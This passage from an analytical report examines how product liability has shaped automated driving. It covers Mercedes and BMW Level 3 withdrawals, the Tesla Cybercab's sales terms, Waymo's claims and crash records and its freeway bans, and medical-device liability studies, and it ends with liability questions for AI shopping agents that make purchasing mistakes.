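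Mercedes' plans are further evidence against liability as the main reason it withdrew its earlier system. According to WardsAuto, the company is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), which would expose it to far larger claims than the earlier one. But carmakers have a reason not to mention fears about liability, since buyers might wonder why the maker did not trust its own system.

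Liability may have had an earlier, indirect effect by narrowing the ODDs. A maker that expects to pay for crashes has good reason to restrict its system to slow traffic and fair weather, and those restrictions made the system hard to sell. The UN allowed speeds above 60 km/h from January 2023, yet Mercedes took almost two more years to reach 95 km/h and BMW never went above 60. Fear of expensive crashes could explain the delay, but the difficulty of the engineering could explain it equally well, and few countries had written the higher limit into national law. The documented reasons for the withdrawal are cost and weak demand.

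In December 2025, by contrast, China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars for trials on designated roads, a Changan at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and an Arcfox at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Companies linked to the makers operate the cars, so the trials don't test what a private owner would owe after a crash. According to S&P Global, mainland China otherwise prohibits hands-free driving at both Level 2 and Level 3. A Chinese maker therefore can't switch to the cheaper hands-free Level 2 system that BMW chose.

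### The Cybercab's terms of sale

Tesla skipped Level 3 and offered customers a car that its occupants cannot drive. Claims Journal's *Tesla Invites Select Customers to Buy Cybercab for Personal Use* (2026) reported that the company announced the invitations to buy on November 13. The Cybercab has two seats and normally no steering wheel or pedals, so there is no driver to warn or blame.

The Cybercab costs $29,990, plus a compulsory $299 monthly subscription for the automation, maintenance and other services. Potter calculates in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* that a buyer would spend about $65,600 over ten years. The car works only within Tesla's service areas in eight Texas and Florida cities, and Tesla can change the boundaries of those areas. Deliveries were due to start in Austin in December 2026.

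*Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026) describes further restrictions in the first sales agreements, which Muller obtained. An owner who sells the car without Tesla's permission faces a penalty of at least $50,000. Tesla can also disable the car remotely. Owners generally need Tesla's approval to earn money with the car or to lend it to someone without riding along.

Yet the owner has to buy the insurance. Muller reports that nobody knows which insurers will cover such a car or how Tesla and the owner would share liability after a crash. Ordinary motor liability insurance pays when the insured person is legally responsible, and a Cybercab owner may have done nothing except choose a destination. Tesla wrote the software and maintains the car. In *Benavides*, Tesla argued that drivers should decide where to use Autopilot, but it would have trouble making a similar argument about the Cybercab because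 Tesla decides where that car may go.

A pedestrian hit by a privately owned Cybercab could still struggle to get compensation. Neither Texas nor Florida requires the insurer to pay first, as Britain does. If the owner was not careless, the pedestrian may have to prove a defect against Tesla, which is expensive for a minor injury. Florida courts hold owners responsible when someone they let drive their car drives carelessly, but it is unsettled whether that applies when software is driving. A 2017 Texas law treated the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator for traffic offences. It is debatable whether the owner of a Cybercab's system is the person who bought the car or the company that rents out its software by the month.

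The federal government is also examining whether Tesla may sell the car in its present form. American makers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards, many of which assume that a car has a brake pedal and mirrors. On September 3, the day Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the certification of an estimated 1,000 of them. The agency is asking to what extent Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards did not apply (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Zoox had taken the slower route of petitioning NHTSA, which approved its request in July (Stan, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, 2026). NHTSA is rewriting several of the standards but said that the existing ones stay in force until it finishes (Xinhua, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*,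 2026).

The inquiry could affect lawsuits as well as sales. Under the *Restatement*, a product that violates a safety regulation, such as a federal standard, is defective with respect to the risks the regulation was meant to reduce. A missing brake pedal might therefore help a plaintiff if a passenger saw the collision coming and had no way to stop the car, but it would help little if the injury came from a software error that no passenger could have corrected in time.

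## Waymo's insurance claims record and its changing operating limits

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, keeps its cars and sells rides in them, whereas Tesla sells the Cybercab and leaves the buyer to insure it. Waymo develops the driving system, runs the fleet with the help of contractors, and decides which roads each trip may use. If one of its cars injures a cyclist, there is no driver to blame and no private owner whose insurance could pay. The cyclist can sue over a defective design or over the way Waymo operated the car, and Waymo pays most of the bill either way. It can still argue that the cyclist or another motorist shares the fault, and the car's manufacturer could be liable if a brake failed.

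This arrangement gives Waymo a stronger reason to spend money on safety than most carmakers have. In the earlier camera example, a maker that paid a third of the damages saved only $66 per car, while a fleet operator that pays 90% saves $180, plus the fares it would have lost while a damaged car was being repaired.

### Selling rides instead of cars

In 2017 Smith argued that companies could pass on liability costs more easily by selling rides than by selling cars. Smith distinguished a company's exposure, the amount it will pay, from its uncertainty about that amount. A carmaker has to recover its exposure through the purchase price, so a safer car can look more expensive than an ordinary one even if its owner later saves on insurance. The carmaker also has to estimate its exposure in advance, and if it doubts the estimate, it may overcharge or delay the launch.

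Suppose a carmaker expects liability of 3 cents a mile from a car that will last 120,000 miles, and adds $3,600 to the price. If the true cost is 6 cents, it owes another $3,600 for every car it has already sold. A ride company that discovers the same mistake after a year can add 15 cents to the fare for a five-mile trip, or stop using the roads where the claims arise.

Waymo's growth fits Smith's argument. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo, while Mercedes and BMW had withdrawn the Level 3 systems they sold to private buyers. But the German companies blamed cost and weak demand, and robotaxis also have a cost advantage because they spread the price of their sensors over far more trips. The Cybercab suggests that recurring payments and control matter more than who owns the car, since Tesla can use the subscription and adjustable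 service area to influence its own income and risk after the sale.

Selling rides offers a company less protection against a fault that its whole fleet shares. The company can raise fares to cover a steady stream of claims, but it earns nothing from rides if the fault takes the whole fleet off the road. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than compensating the person its car injured.

### The Swiss Re claims studies

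Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), has twice compared Waymo's claims with those of human drivers. Waymo researchers co-wrote both studies, which counted third-party liability claims, in which somebody seeks payment for harm the insured driver allegedly caused. Waymo (2023) announced the first results, and Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) announced the second.

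| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 3.8 million | 25.3 million |
| Cities | San Francisco, Phoenix | San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin |
| Property damage claims, compared with all drivers | 76% fewer | 88% fewer |
| Bodily injury claims, compared with all drivers | None | 92% fewer |
| Property damage claims, compared with cars from 2018 to 2021 | | 86% fewer |
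| Bodily injury claims, compared with cars from 2018 to 2021 | | 90% fewer |

For the second study, Swiss Re built its human baseline from about 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, matched to the zip codes where Waymo operates. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. Waymo's advantage barely shrank in a comparison with newer cars, which is a harder test because many of them brake automatically.

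A liability claim is closer to a judgment of fault than a crash report is. If a distracted motorist runs into the back of a stopped Waymo, the company may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but the motorist's insurer pays. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analysed the reports that operators filed under the federal order and found that this pattern is common. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, while human-driven cars struck and were struck equally often.

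Claims data have their own distortions. An injured person may pursue a claim against a rich company harder than one against a neighbour, or may drop it after seeing the robotaxi's video. Injury claims can also take years to settle, and both of Waymo's injury claims were still open when the second study came out.

The human baseline is also open to criticism, because insurers know how many cars they cover better than how far people drive them. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, objected that the first baseline relied on estimated mileage, which might be inaccurate. They instead compared Waymo with human Uber drivers in San Francisco and found that Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles and Uber had 15.5. Waymo's figure came from only about 14 crashes, and a crash count includes crashes that other people caused, so the result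 doesn't contradict Swiss Re's, though it suggests that professional drivers are a tougher comparison than the general public. Waymo's record also can't be assumed to apply to other companies, since Cruise's driverless cars crashed more than four times as often.

Swiss Re's second study covers less than a tenth of the distance Waymo has now driven. The public evidence for the remaining distance consists of crash reports.

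### What 271 million miles show

In its newest comparison, Waymo counts 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. These figures include every crash in which the Waymo was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault. The results for injury crashes vary by city:

| Area | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
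|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's own rate differs little between Phoenix and San Francisco, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on how Waymo calculates that benchmark. Waymo gives extra weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. Both adjustments are reasonable, and without the second, the overall reduction would still be about 74%.

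The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently checked Waymo's crash record over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, compared with human drivers, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The advantage was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 4% worse than human drivers. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other operator, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

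Another objection is that robotaxis often have nobody inside who could be injured. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car, which accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in how often a crash injured someone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This is a good answer for the overall record, but it doesn't show how well the cars protect their passengers.

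At the national rate, human drivers would have killed roughly three people over 271 million miles, which is too few for a useful comparison of deaths alone. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare. The 82% figure is therefore not evidence that its cars are safe on freeways, which caused the company the most trouble in 2026.

An insurer asked to cover freeway trips has to decide how much the city record is worth. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) treats this as a problem in credibility theory, the method by which actuaries blend a customer's own short record with a broader average. In a simple version,

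estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × human rate, where Z = m / (m + k)

Here m is the distance driven under the relevant conditions, and k sets how much driving the insurer needs before it trusts the record. Suppose k is 20 million miles and Waymo's observed claim rate is a tenth of the human rate. With 271 million city miles, Z is 0.93, and the insurer would charge about 16% of the human rate. With 5 million freeway miles and an equally good record, Z is 0.2, and the insurer would charge 82% of the human rate. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company might pay much more to insure a new type of road even if nothing has gone wrong there.

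### The reference driver and the reasonable driver

Waymo compares its software with a hypothetical careful driver as well as with the average driver. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the search for a benchmark that reflects "a nominal safe driver's behavior" rather than drivers at their worst. The company's later model, NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), represents a driver who is sober, is already looking at the hazard, and takes as long as a human would to react once the situation becomes dangerous.

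Engineers put a model of a fully attentive human driver into a simulated traffic conflict, calculate when it would brake or steer, and then run Waymo's software through the same scene. In 2022 Waymo reported results for simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which the simulated car had to respond to another road user's mistake. Waymo's software prevented 75% of the collisions, and the model driver prevented 62.5%. The benchmark works only in simulation, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while fully attentive.

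Negligence law compares a driver with a reasonable one who is sober and attentive, but a jury also considers how the driver got into the dangerous situation. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car should have been more cautious near a school at drop-off time.

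Waymo's comparison starts when the child appears, but a reasonable driver who saw double-parked cars outside a school might already have slowed down. Slowing slightly, to 15 mph, would have been enough for the car to stop before reaching the child, given the same braking over the same distance. Waymo could therefore lose an argument about the car's speed even if its software performed much better than the reference driver. A plaintiff could also argue that a machine with sensors on every side should meet a higher standard than any human.

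A company with a low overall crash rate can still be liable for an avoidable crash, just as the surgeon with the best record in a hospital still owes damages for leaving a sponge in a patient. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance and an automated fleet has 18. If six of the 18 happen because cars drive into closed lanes, which a sober and attentive person would rarely do, the company may be liable for all six even though its fleet had 82 fewer crashes overall. Waymo says its crash comparison is not meant to establish a reasonable level of safety, and it uses its safety case for that purpose.

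The overall record can still help the defence. If a plaintiff proposes that the cars should brake earlier, Waymo can use fleet data to argue that earlier braking would cause more rear-end collisions than it would prevent. A strong record would also help Waymo argue against punitive damages.

### Changing the software or the service area

Waymo can respond to a dangerous situation by changing its software or by keeping its cars away from it. It has mostly changed the software, and freeways are the only case where it restricted operations first.

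| Problem | First to act | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix, December 2023 | Waymo | New software; recall of 444 cars, February 2024 |
| A car hits a utility pole in Phoenix, May 2024 | Waymo | New software and maps; recall of 672 cars, June 2024 |
| Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers, 2022 to 2024 | NHTSA, with an investigation in May 2024 | New software by December 2024; recall of 1,212 cars, May 2025 |
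| Cars pass stopped school buses, 2025 | NHTSA, with an investigation in October 2025 | New software in November; recall of 3,067 cars, December 2025 |
| Cars enter freeway construction zones, May 2026 | Unclear | Waymo halts freeway rides and California's DMV imposes restrictions; recall of nearly 4,000 cars, June 2026 |
| Cars enter another freeway construction zone, November 2026 | California DMV | No driverless freeway trips in California; Waymo then halts them elsewhere |

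Neither Waymo nor the regulators cited a lawsuit as a reason for these changes. Most of these cases gave people little to sue over. The collisions with the truck, the pole and the barriers injured nobody, and a child who gets off a school bus safely has no claim, however close the robotaxi came. Regulators could act before anyone was injured. Waymo may still have been thinking about future claims, since a robotaxi could hit a child in a later incident.

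The school bus problem was Waymo's clearest opportunity to reduce risk by limiting its service. Austin's school district reported further violations after the software update and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Waymo declined and continued to work on the software. The restriction would have stopped service during some of Waymo's busiest hours, but it would have protected children without relying on the cars to recognise a stopped bus.

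California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways under both its deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The ban came six days after three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 on November 5, an incident described in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

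The DMV found that Waymo's cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV noted that this happened after earlier restrictions and corrective measures, so the June recall had evidently not solved the problem. The freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to the company's freeway rides in the state that year.

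The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo stopped freeway trips everywhere else too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo said it wanted to "evaluate our performance" and emphasised that the Route 101 incident had involved no collision or injury (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

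Liability could explain the wider pause better than it explains the ban. If a Waymo car had killed a road worker in Phoenix after a regulator called the cars an imminent hazard, the regulator's finding would have been strong evidence to a jury that Waymo knew of the danger and kept operating. But the company also had reason to fear action by NHTSA or another state, and no public document shows which concern led to the pause.

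### Federal driving tests and an open-door lawsuit

In July 2026, between the two freeway halts, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described plans for federal rules on how automated cars behave. According to Claims Journal, the agency will first ask the public and the industry to help identify "behavioral competencies", and then set tests to measure them. It wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Morrison said the standards should be objective enough for a maker to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. He also told developers to keep their cars from obstructing emergency crews. NHTSA planned to discuss that problem with them without waiting for the new rules.

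A test for construction zones might have caught Waymo's fault before the cars carried passengers on freeways. But road crews arrange cones, signs and trucks in many ways, and a maker could tune its software to the arrangements in the test. NHTSA would have to vary the arrangements, which would make it harder to promise makers certainty. In court, failing the test would hurt a maker more than passing would help it, because a plaintiff could point to a situation the test left out.

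Some injuries would fall outside any driving test. In June 2025 Jenifer Hanki, a cyclist, sued Waymo in San Francisco after a passenger getting out of one of its cars opened a door into her path. She alleges that the car stopped where it should not have and that its system for warning passengers about approaching cyclists failed. Waymo chose the stopping place and designed the warning, but the passenger opened the door, so a jury could divide the fault between them even though the car had no human driver.

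A trial would show how a jury treats a company that is a car's maker, owner and driver, but it would be unusual. Smith found that only 3% of the roughly 4,000 vehicle injury suits that ended in federal district courts in 2015 reached trial. Waymo also has a reason to settle a strong claim, because a verdict on where its cars stop would apply to a decision they make at the end of every ride.

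## How much of the engineering change was due to liability

The best-documented causes of redesign in the seven cases are regulators' investigations, permit decisions and companies' own safety reviews. None of the public filings and investigation reports attributes a design change to a lawsuit, a verdict or an insurer's demand. Liability may still have contributed, and the table grades the evidence for that. The strongest evidence is a documented reason for the change, followed by the timing of the change, and the weakest is that the change fits the incentive liability creates.

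| Design feature and change | Pressure before the change | Evidence that liability contributed | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disengagement:** at least 10 seconds to take over from a lane-keeping system | UN negotiations; British insurers' demand for adequate notice | Fits the incentive | Regulators wanted a workable handover, whoever paid for crashes |
| **Driver monitoring:** Tesla's stricter warnings and suspensions, 2023 | NHTSA's investigation; the pending *Benavides* suit | Timing only | NHTSA's investigation, which the recall record documents |
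| **ODD:** Mercedes and BMW keep Level 3 to slow traffic | The prospect of paying for crashes | Fits the incentive | Driving faster was technically harder |
| **ODD:** Waymo stops freeway trips outside California, 2026 | California's freeway ban | Fits the incentive | Fear of action by other regulators |
| **Recording:** British law reformers recommend logging a car's location | Insurers' duty to pay victims first | Documented reason | Investigators and prosecutors need the same data |
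| **Post-crash behaviour:** Cruise's cars stay put after a collision like the one in San Francisco | The crash, a likely injury claim and the loss of permits | Fits the incentive | The crash itself, and the conditions for regaining the permits |
| **Safety case:** Uber publishes a template, 2019 | The Tempe death, a settled claim, two safety reviews and the NTSB's inquiry | Timing only | The reviews and the inquiry |

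Recording is the exception, where the influence of liability came through British insurers. But the documented effect is on a recommendation to ministers, not on the design of any car.

Public records probably understate liability's influence. A recall filing has to explain the defect and how the maker identified it, so a regulator's questions appear there. But companies discuss lawsuits with their lawyers, usually in confidence, and most settlements are secret.

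Liability can also affect a design before anyone has a claim. Soon after the Tempe crash, Mobility Engineering Technology's *When Autonomy Underperforms* advised engineers to include legal questions in their analysis of possible failures, asking which alternative designs could do the same job, which standards might apply, and what they could learn from cases in the news. An engineer who followed this advice might choose a safer design without mentioning liability in any public document. However, the article does not show that anyone followed it.

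### Fleets, drivers, courts and budgets

A company that owns its cars bears more of the cost of crashes than one that sells them, so liability should affect its designs more. Waymo's repeated software updates fit that expectation, but Uber's removal of the second operator from its own test cars does not.

Over-the-air updates have narrowed the practical difference between a company's own fleet and the cars it sells, since Tesla's recall reached nearly all of two million cars. But a seller has to please its customers, and Tesla left part of the remedy optional. An update also can't add missing hardware.

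The presence of a driver has a larger effect on how much the maker pays in damages. The *Benavides* jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver, McGee, and Tesla's chief executive announced looser monitoring four months later. At Level 3, Mercedes and BMW could not blame a driver for looking away, and they limited their systems to slow traffic. But regulators also treat the two kinds of system differently. California requires a permit for a driverless car but not for a private owner's Level 2 system, so a driverless operator's caution may come from fear of losing its permit.

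Courts also act much more slowly than permit authorities. The *Benavides* verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the appeal is still pending. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after its crash and barred Waymo from freeways six days after its cars entered a closed section of road. The maker may have replaced the design by the time a jury reaches a verdict, whereas a permit decision applies to the software now on the road and stops the company's income immediately. But a lawsuit can compensate the victim and bring evidence like McGee's 23 strikeouts into open court, which a suspended permit can't do.

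Large companies have been able to afford the payouts so far, but a start-up worth $50 million could not pay an award like the one in *Benavides*. It would lose the same $50 million whether the jury awarded $60 million or $240 million, so any liability beyond what it is worth makes no difference to it. The victims would then have a reason to sue its richer suppliers.

### Evidence from medical devices

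Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied a case in which liability risk led suppliers to leave the market for implant materials. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its product, and many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Large suppliers then began to withdraw, even from supplying materials for implants that had caused no trouble.

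The study compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It left out jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits. Patenting of the remaining implants still fell by 36% relative to other devices after 1990. The drop was larger among American companies than among foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers. Patenting of the polymers themselves did not fall, because implants were only a small part of the suppliers' business.

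In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patenting began to recover four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the cost of any injuries those devices might have caused. They reached the same main conclusion in the published version, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022).

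Automated driving could be vulnerable in the same way if it depended on chip or sensor makers that earned most of their money elsewhere. There is little sign of this so far. Luminar lost its contract with Mercedes because it had not met the terms, not because it withdrew for fear of lawsuits. PACCAR's request for an observer in Aurora's trucks is a closer parallel, since a supplier restricted how a developer used its product, but the request alone doesn't show that PACCAR was worried about being sued. Victims also have less reason to sue suppliers when the developer has a rich parent company, as Waymo does. The 36% figure therefore shows how far liability can spread through a supply chain, but it is not an estimate for cars.

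*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020 and found that companies that face mass lawsuits themselves respond differently. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the affected category. Rivals' applications in that category also fell, by about half as much. Applications in other categories and patenting did not fall, and applications in the affected category recovered within about two years of the litigation's end.

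Devices introduced during and after the litigation also seemed safer, with deaths and injuries making up a smaller share of their reported problems. This measure is imperfect because the researchers didn't know how often doctors used each device. The federal crash reports have the same problem because mileage is missing.

Manufacturers may delay new products partly because they fear that a plaintiff will use a redesign as evidence against the old product. A similar fear could slow a carmaker, but a recall can force it to act, and Tesla changed Autopilot while *Benavides* was pending. The medical litigation also involved an average of 913 new claims a year in each affected category, far more than the injury suits over Autopilot. A 40% slowdown is therefore probably too high an estimate for driving systems.

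For 20 years the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, kept millions of injury and malfunction reports in a database that the public could not see. The study also found that reports in the FDA's public database predicted lawsuits, while the hidden ones did not. If crash reports work the same way, NHTSA's decisions about which narratives to withhold also affect how often victims sue.

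In 2008, the Supreme Court shielded medical devices from many state lawsuits once they had passed the FDA's strictest review. Litigation over those devices then fell, and the remaining lawsuits were no longer associated with a decline in new products. No American agency conducts a similar review of driving software before a carmaker sells it, so a similar shield for cars would remove the lawsuits without the safety check that justified the shield for devices.

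### Does liability encourage research?

Moderate liability seems to increase spending on research. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared liability costs and research spending across large American manufacturers. At the average level of liability, those costs raised research intensity, the share of a company's resources that it spends on research, by 15%. At very high levels, the effect became negative. Liability had a stronger effect on research into products than on research into manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were responding to claims over defective designs.

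Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same body of work. Industries with rapid technological change had higher liability costs relative to sales, which Viscusi took as a sign that courts dislike novelty. But the same pattern would appear if new products had more faults, as they may. Viscusi also acknowledged that it is difficult to tell what caused what.

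Known payouts suggest that large driving companies face liability in the range that encourages research. Cruise's settlement was less than half a percent of its annualized 2023 losses. But companies plan for what they expect to pay, and one large punitive award can raise that expectation sharply. Research spending is also a poor measure of safety, because a company could spend it making its cars faster or cheaper.

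### When other drivers respond

Making automated cars more careful may lead the people around them to take less care. Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, modelled this with a lawmaker, one maker of fully automated cars and a population of human drivers. The lawmaker sets the standard of care, the maker chooses the quality of its sensors, and the drivers then decide how careful to be. In the main example, the probability of a crash when an automated car meets a human driver is

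P = 1 / (10a + 10h + 1)

where a is the automated car's level of care and h is the human's. Suppose both start at 0.5, which makes P about 9.1%. If the maker doubles its level to 1, P falls to 6.3%. If drivers respond by relaxing to 0.2, P rises again to 7.7%, which cancels half of the improvement.

In the simulations, people drove less carefully around automated cars than around one another, but total crashes still fell as automated cars spread. When makers were held to a much stricter standard than drivers, the automated cars were very careful, but human drivers became careless. Di and colleagues warned that such a rule might hold back the technology in its early stages.

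Their own extension of the model, in which the public's fear of crashes determines how widely people use automated cars, gives the opposite result. Automated cars took 36% of the market under the strict rule and 28% under a rule equally lopsided against human drivers, because safer cars caused less alarm. But the extension leaves out prices, which strict liability would probably raise, so it does not settle whether liability speeds or slows adoption.

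Di and colleagues' model is most useful as a warning to count everyone's crashes, including those between human drivers and automated cars. It covers only Level 5 cars, so it leaves out handovers and driver monitoring. To match the model to real crash rates, they used Waymo's disengagements to represent encounters in traffic, although companies had wide discretion over what they counted as a disengagement.

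If all cars were automated, holding makers liable for every crash might not improve safety. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a collision in which two owners each lose $25,000. Each maker compensates the other car's owner and recovers the money by charging its own customers by the mile. Each owner receives $25,000 in compensation but pays $25,000 in charges, so each still bears the original $25,000 loss, as if there were no liability.

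Neither owner faces the full $50,000 that the crash cost society, so both have too little reason to pay for a safer car or to travel less. Shavell proposes that makers pay the damages to the state. Each owner would then bear a $25,000 loss and $25,000 in charges, which together equal the full cost of the crash.

This result holds only if both victims are customers of a maker that is paying for the same crash. Herzberg, Benavides Leon and the woman Cruise's car dragged were on foot. They paid no mileage charge, so damages to them or their families would not cancel out in this way. Shavell's argument will matter more if automated cars come to make up most traffic.

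### Harsh juries or sheltered makers?

There is still dispute over whether makers face too much liability or too little. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, predicted in 2020 that juries would be harsh on automated cars. After almost any crash, an expert can propose a few lines of code that would have prevented it, and in hindsight leaving them out looks careless. People also tend to fear unfamiliar technology, and studies suggest they react especially badly when a safety product causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

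Juries have also punished companies for weighing safety against cost. In 1999 a jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors, which had rejected a safer fuel tank that would have cost $8.59 more per vehicle. A judge later cut the award. Marchant and Bazzi feared that liability would delay cars that could save thousands of lives a year. They compared this risk to the lawsuits that were driving vaccines off the market before Congress intervened in 1986.

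Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argued more broadly that the benefits of product liability do not clearly justify its costs for a wide range of products. Part of the case against product liability is that buyers can avoid a product with a bad reputation. This argument is weaker for cars, because pedestrians don't choose the cars that might hit them.

The verdicts so far only partly support Marchant and Bazzi. Juries cleared Tesla in two Autopilot cases in 2023, and a Florida appeals court barred punitive damages in a third case in 2025. The $200 million in punitive damages in *Benavides* is the kind of award they feared. But that case involved a Level 2 system, and the plaintiffs accused Tesla of exaggerating the system's abilities and hiding data. Marchant and Bazzi had warned that overstated safety claims and secrecy would provoke juries. No jury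 appears to have ruled yet on an injury caused by a fully driverless car with a better safety record than human drivers.

The pace of deployment is harder to reconcile with the fear that liability would delay it. Waymo has driven more than 271 million driverless miles without special protection from lawsuits. Tesla began inviting customers to buy the Cybercab while it was still appealing the *Benavides* verdict. The documented reasons Cruise, Mercedes and BMW withdrew are mainly cost and weak demand, and a regulator took Waymo off California's freeways. Companies might have expanded faster with less liability, or liability may have deterred smaller developers from starting.

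Plaintiffs' lawyers make the opposite complaint, that manufacturers can avoid paying for crashes by leaving a human formally in charge. Marchant and Bazzi report that the American Association for Justice, which represents these lawyers, called this a "moral crumple zone", borrowing Elish's term, and asked for truly strict liability. The idea that the human remains responsible goes back at least to a case from the 1940s, in which an American court blamed the pilot of a plane that crashed on autopilot, because someone still had to keep a lookout.

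The evidence supports this complaint better than it supports the fear of delay, at least for Level 2. Prosecutors charged Uber's operator, not the company, and Tesla has won cases by blaming the driver. But *Benavides* shows that blaming the driver doesn't fully protect a company, and Waymo gave up that protection when it removed the driver.

The two complaints can also both be true, because a maker may avoid most ordinary claims and still face an occasional enormous award. In the invented example of the $150 camera, a maker that pays a third of the damages saves only $66 per car by fitting it, $84 short of breaking even. Since the camera prevents 40% of the crashes in question, it would save that $84 only if the maker expected to pay about $210 per car in punitive damages without it. Across 2.03 million cars, that is $426 million, or slightly more than two punitive awards the size of the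 one in *Benavides*. If the appeals court limited the punitive damages to $42.57 million, as Tesla has asked, it would be ten awards.

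## Liability rules that reach software agents today

The driving lawsuits were mostly about injuries and deaths. A software agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on a user's computer, accounts or websites. It is more likely to cause financial loss than physical injury, and courts are much less willing to compensate people for financial loss.

Suppose a woman asks a shopping agent to buy a battery for her electric bicycle for no more than €500. The agent misreads a wholesale listing, orders 20 batteries at €450 each and pays €9,000 from her bank account. She has spent €8,550 more than she needed to.

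### The seller, the bank and the agent's maker

A person whose software agent buys something by mistake probably has a binding contract with the seller. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the deal. The Act sometimes lets people undo mistakes they make when dealing with somebody else's software, but it gives no similar right when their own software makes the mistake.

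A court might cancel the order if the seller knew it was an error, but that is hard to show when machines do the trading. In 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the trades in 2020 because the programmer on the winning side had not planned to exploit anyone's mistake when he wrote the software. An order for 20 batteries from a wholesaler looks far more normal than those trades.

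European consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, which would solve most of her problem if she noticed in time. The right does not cover flights or hotel rooms booked for fixed dates, and American law has no general equivalent. Her bank may not cover the loss either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their own AI agents cause.

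Her only remaining option is to claim against the company that made the agent. Its terms of service probably cap what it owes her, often at a year's subscription fees or a small fixed sum. If she pays €20 a month, she might get back €240. A court could strike out such a cap under European law on unfair contract terms, but she would still have to show that the company broke its contract.

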